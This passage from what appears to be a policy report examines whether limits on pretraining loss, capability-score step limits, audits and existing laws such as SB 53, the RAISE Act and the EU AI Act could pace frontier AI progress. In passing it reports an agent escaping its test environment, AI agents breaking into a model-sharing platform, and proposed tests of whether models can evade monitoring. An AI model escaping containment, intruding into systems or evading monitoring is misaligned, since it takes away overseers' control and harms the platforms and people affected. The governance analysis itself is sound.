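Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses the large capability gains that developers now get from the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

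| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At 13.6 points a year, that gain equals about 19 months of progress, and a limit on loss would not have caught any of it. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

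Developers could also easily game the measure by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese report on the reply, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

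Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore make each step in capability smaller but the resulting model less safe.

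Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But the main figures against the limit are OpenAI's own losses, and Ivanov's independent estimate points the same way. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, then estimated how fast capability rose over time among models with the same perplexity:

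**share of progress left under a limit = 6.9 points a year ÷ 13.3 points a year = 52%**

A limit on perplexity would thus at most halve the speed of progress (the interval for the share of speed that remains is 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit made reinforcement learning the only way to make progress. Halving the speed would still matter. If AI has doubled the speed of research, halving it would return progress to roughly the old trend, for which developers sized their margins.

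A limit may also lead to a sudden jump when it is raised. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train. When the limit rises, they would then take a larger step than they could have taken before. Regulators would do better to raise a limit in several small stages than all at once.

### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. According to Faisal, the others are a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. This combination is harder to game than loss alone, but it requires giving auditors access to unreleased models.

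A capability score would also make it possible to limit each step to a set number of months of progress at the past rate. Suppose the limit is six months of progress between outside reviews. Anthropic's figures imply a rate of 67.4 points a year in the two months before Mythos Preview, compared with 15.7 before that, so the step was worth 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate. The rule would have required a review before Anthropic used or released the model more widely. *Over eight months of progress in two* asks whether that step was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, and reviewers could at least have started collecting evidence on that question. The limit would have to apply to total progress since the last review, or a developer could avoid a review by dividing one big step into two models a week apart.

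Another proposal would delay a jump's effect on AI research without limiting the jump's size. Amodei suggests that developers should not use a new frontier model for AI research until a set number of days after training. A 30-day wait, for example, would give testers time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles that Amodei (2026) recommends for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* include a speed limit on fully self-improving AI, audits, and evaluators who have the same access as employees.

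Both companies have voluntarily slowed down at least once. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin quotes. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also covers. These delays are evidence that companies will sometimes hold back in a race. But each company chose when to do so, and neither delay was long enough to build a safeguard that takes nine months.

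### What current law supplies

Few of these rules are law. Existing laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report incidents, and training compute determines which models they cover. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) describes the European Commission's powers.

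| Rule | What it requires or allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue do the same within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers since August 2026 |
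| White House accord | Companies set safety standards and best practices | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

If an organisation has six months of warning, a 15-day reporting deadline takes up about 8% of it and a 72-hour deadline less than 2%, so both are fast enough for a slow threat. But the report goes to the state, so a health department gains time only if officials pass the information on. More importantly, the deadline starts with an incident, so a developer whose new model is seven months ahead of the trend has nothing to report under these deadlines until something goes wrong.

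The Commission's powers come closest to what a sudden jump requires, because it can restrict a model's sale before the model causes harm. It is unclear how quickly the Commission could use them. Open-weight models catch up in about four months, so an evaluation that takes longer than that would protect few people from misuse.

Six companies have agreed under the White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. According to Mowshowitz, Altman has said that the discussion of perplexity could contribute to the accord's standards. Developers could therefore agree on step limits through the accord, but a company could still leave once a limit started to cost it money.

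*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. For example, if the state asked developers to publish test intervals and margins in their safety frameworks, other governments could copy the requirement.

### The case against designing for jumps

A rule that responds to jumps will sometimes respond to noise. If one period in five really contains an acceleration, about 60% of the alarms from Ho and colleagues' test would be false. The remaining 40% still justify a precaution if it prevents enough harm when the alarm is real:

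**harm prevented in a real case ÷ cost of one precaution > 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5**

An extra week of testing is easy to justify if the threat is a wave of attacks on hospitals, but a six-month pause across the industry is much harder to justify on one noisy signal. False alarms also do harm that the formula leaves out, because developers and officials who have seen three may ignore the fourth. This is a good reason to start with less disruptive responses, such as more tests and early notice to defenders, and to save restrictions for cases where the tests confirm the danger.

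Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei describes losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Even if that is too optimistic, delaying a useful model harms people who never find out about it, which makes them harder to count than the victims of an attack. A single six-week delay is modest, but if a rule imposed one on every generation of models, and generations otherwise came every four months, the same progress would take about a third longer. Amodei still favours slowing down because he thinks progress will seem fast anyway and the time gained can reduce serious risks.

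Perhaps the most serious objection is that rules become fixed on the wrong threat. Legislators chose compute thresholds because compute is easy to count and had been a fair guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

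backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on checking compute. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it refers only to "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, a threshold that misses several models near the frontier is in the wrong place. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more models until algorithms improve by another factor of ten.

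Companies can correct such mistakes faster than legislatures. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of the revisions clarified when its threshold for AI research applies. The same freedom let it drop the commitment to pause. A law could keep some of that speed while adding some of the stability of a statute. It would fix the duty, such as a margin large enough for a doubled pace, and leave the measure to an agency that has to renew it every six months. If the agency failed to renew it, the strictest recent version would stay in force, giving developers a reason to help find a better measure instead of waiting for the old one to lapse.
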